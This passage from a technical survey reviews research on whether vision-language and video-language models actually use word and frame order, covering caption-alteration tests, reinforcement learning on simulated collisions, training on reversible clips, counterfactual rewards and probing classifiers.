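NegCLIP's advantage over CLIP shrank from 10.4 to 7.1 points on the stricter measure, so most of it doesn't come from merely detecting that a caption was altered. In a similar test with replaced words, the accuracy advantage of a model called DAC-LLM over CLIP fell from 26 points on the usual measure to only 2 on the strict one. DAC-LLM gave low scores to nearly all altered captions, whether or not they were still correct. Training on both alterations that kept captions correct and alterations that made them wrong made models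 more consistent, because detecting an alteration was no longer enough to succeed.

### Rewarding correct answers about videos

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to each question, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. In *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?*, Sadhu and Cooper (2026) trained four video models this way. In the main version, the questions were about simulated collisions, and the models received a reward for the right answer and a small one for the right format.

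The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on 105 new questions about what would have happened under different circumstances. Each question had four options.

| Input | Before | After | Additional correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames in order | 37.1% | 41.9% | 5 |
| Frames shuffled | 40.0% | 42.9% | 3 |
| No video | 17.1% | 27.6% | 11 |

After training, the model improved almost as much on shuffled frames as on ordered ones (first row). Before training, it answered three fewer questions correctly with ordered frames than with shuffled ones, and afterwards one fewer. A change of two questions is no evidence that it learned to use order.

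The improvement was largest without any video, so training changed something that doesn't depend on the frames. The model may mostly have learned to give an answer in the right format, rather than to guess cleverly from the text. The original score of 17.1% is below the 25% expected from random guessing, perhaps because the model often failed to give a usable answer, and always choosing the most common letter would score 31.4%.

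But the test was too small to rule out a sizeable effect, since the 95% interval for the gain on ordered frames runs from −5.6 to +15.1 points.

The smaller Qwen3-VL-4B gave a more promising result after the same training. Its accuracy rose from 16.2% to 35.2% on ordered frames but only from 20.0% to 22.9% on shuffled ones, a 12.4-point advantage for ordered frames with an interval from 2.7 to 22.0. However, Sadhu and Cooper calculated 41 such intervals, and three excluded zero, when about two would do so by chance even if order never mattered. Another version of the 4B model, trained partly on putting shuffled clips back in order, was more accurate but gained no clear advantage from ordered frames, scoring 50.5% with ordered frames and 49.5% with shuffled ones.

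Training on collisions also lowered the 8B model's accuracy on questions about real videos from 70.7% to 44.0%. Adding real videos to the training data largely prevented this drop.

The data may explain why the 8B model showed no clear gain from order. Shuffled frames can still reveal the original sequence, so the reward didn't require the model to use the order it was given. Sadhu and Cooper suggest training on examples whose correct answer changes when the events happen in another order.

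### Training on clips and their reversals

Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ORDO*, built such examples for the same 8B model and several others. A clip of a ball speeding up, played backwards, shows a ball slowing down. If the training data contain both equally often, the unordered frames $C$ satisfy

$$P(C \mid Y = \text{speeding up}) = P(C \mid Y = \text{slowing down}),$$

so no model that ignores order can tell the two labels apart better than by guessing. Luan and colleagues generated 4,000 clips, many of them in reversible pairs like this, and trained on them with the correct answers instead of reinforcement learning. They then tested Qwen3-VL-8B on TOMATO, a benchmark about motion in other videos.

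| Test frames | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| In order | 33.6% | 48.6% |
| Shuffled | 24.9% | 24.3% |
| Reversed, scored by the original answer | 24.6% | 23.7% |

Unlike the training on collisions, this training raised accuracy only when the frames were in order. Across four motion benchmarks, the model gained an average of 4.9 points, while a copy trained on the same clips with shuffled frames lost 0.8. Qwen3-VL-8B could therefore learn to use frame order better than it originally did.

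Tests on reversed videos suggest that the model learned more than how to detect disrupted input. On questions where reversing the video makes a different option correct, the model chose that option for 47.3% of the reversed videos, up from 25.8% before training. It also improved on TimeBlind, the benchmark of paired videos described earlier, where the share of items with all four answers right rose from 20.2% to 33.3%.

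Training helped even when the data did not fully meet the strict condition. When Luan and colleagues let some labels depend on clues such as the length of the clip, the same model still gained 4.4 points on average, probably because many of the other labels still required order. When none of the labels required it, the average fell by 1.4 points. The training did make the model 7.3 points worse at counting repeated movements on one benchmark.

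Reinforcement learning can also increase the use of order if the reward depends on it. *Video-R1* (2025) gives correct answers a bonus when the model does better on ordered than on shuffled frames. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning*, point out a weakness in this. The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for its group and divides by the group's standard deviation. If $c_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and every correct answer gets the same bonus $B$, the result is

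$$\frac{(1+B)(c_i - \bar{c})}{(1+B)\,\sigma_c} = \frac{c_i - \bar{c}}{\sigma_c},$$

so the bonus cancels out.

Du and colleagues instead directly reward a model's answers to altered videos. If reversing or mirroring a video should change the answer, they reward the model for no longer giving the original one. If it shouldn't, as with a question about an object's colour, they reward the model for keeping its answer. The second rule discourages the model from changing its answer just because a video looks altered, much as correct reordered captions did for CLIP.

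They tested Qwen3-VL-8B on pairs of videos with opposite answers, counting a pair only if both answers were right. Their training raised the score from 50.4% to 58.1%, compared with 52.4% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 54.5% with the *Video-R1* bonus. Since the bonus did better than ordinary reinforcement learning, it may not cancel completely in practice. Their training also improved results on videos with two events swapped, an alteration it hadn't included.

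To find what the models had lacked before training, Luan and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's vectors whether an object was speeding up or slowing down. In the original Qwen3-VL-8B, the classifiers were right 80% of the time using the vectors of the video tokens, but at most 62% using the vector from which the model produces its answer. After training, accuracy on the answer vector was 80% in the final layers. The original model had therefore already computed the information but had not been using it to answer. In another model, Molmo2-8B, the classifiers reached only 61% on the video tokens before training and 86% afterwards, so training seems to have created the information in a form the classifiers could read. With 164 clips, each figure is uncertain by about 7 points.
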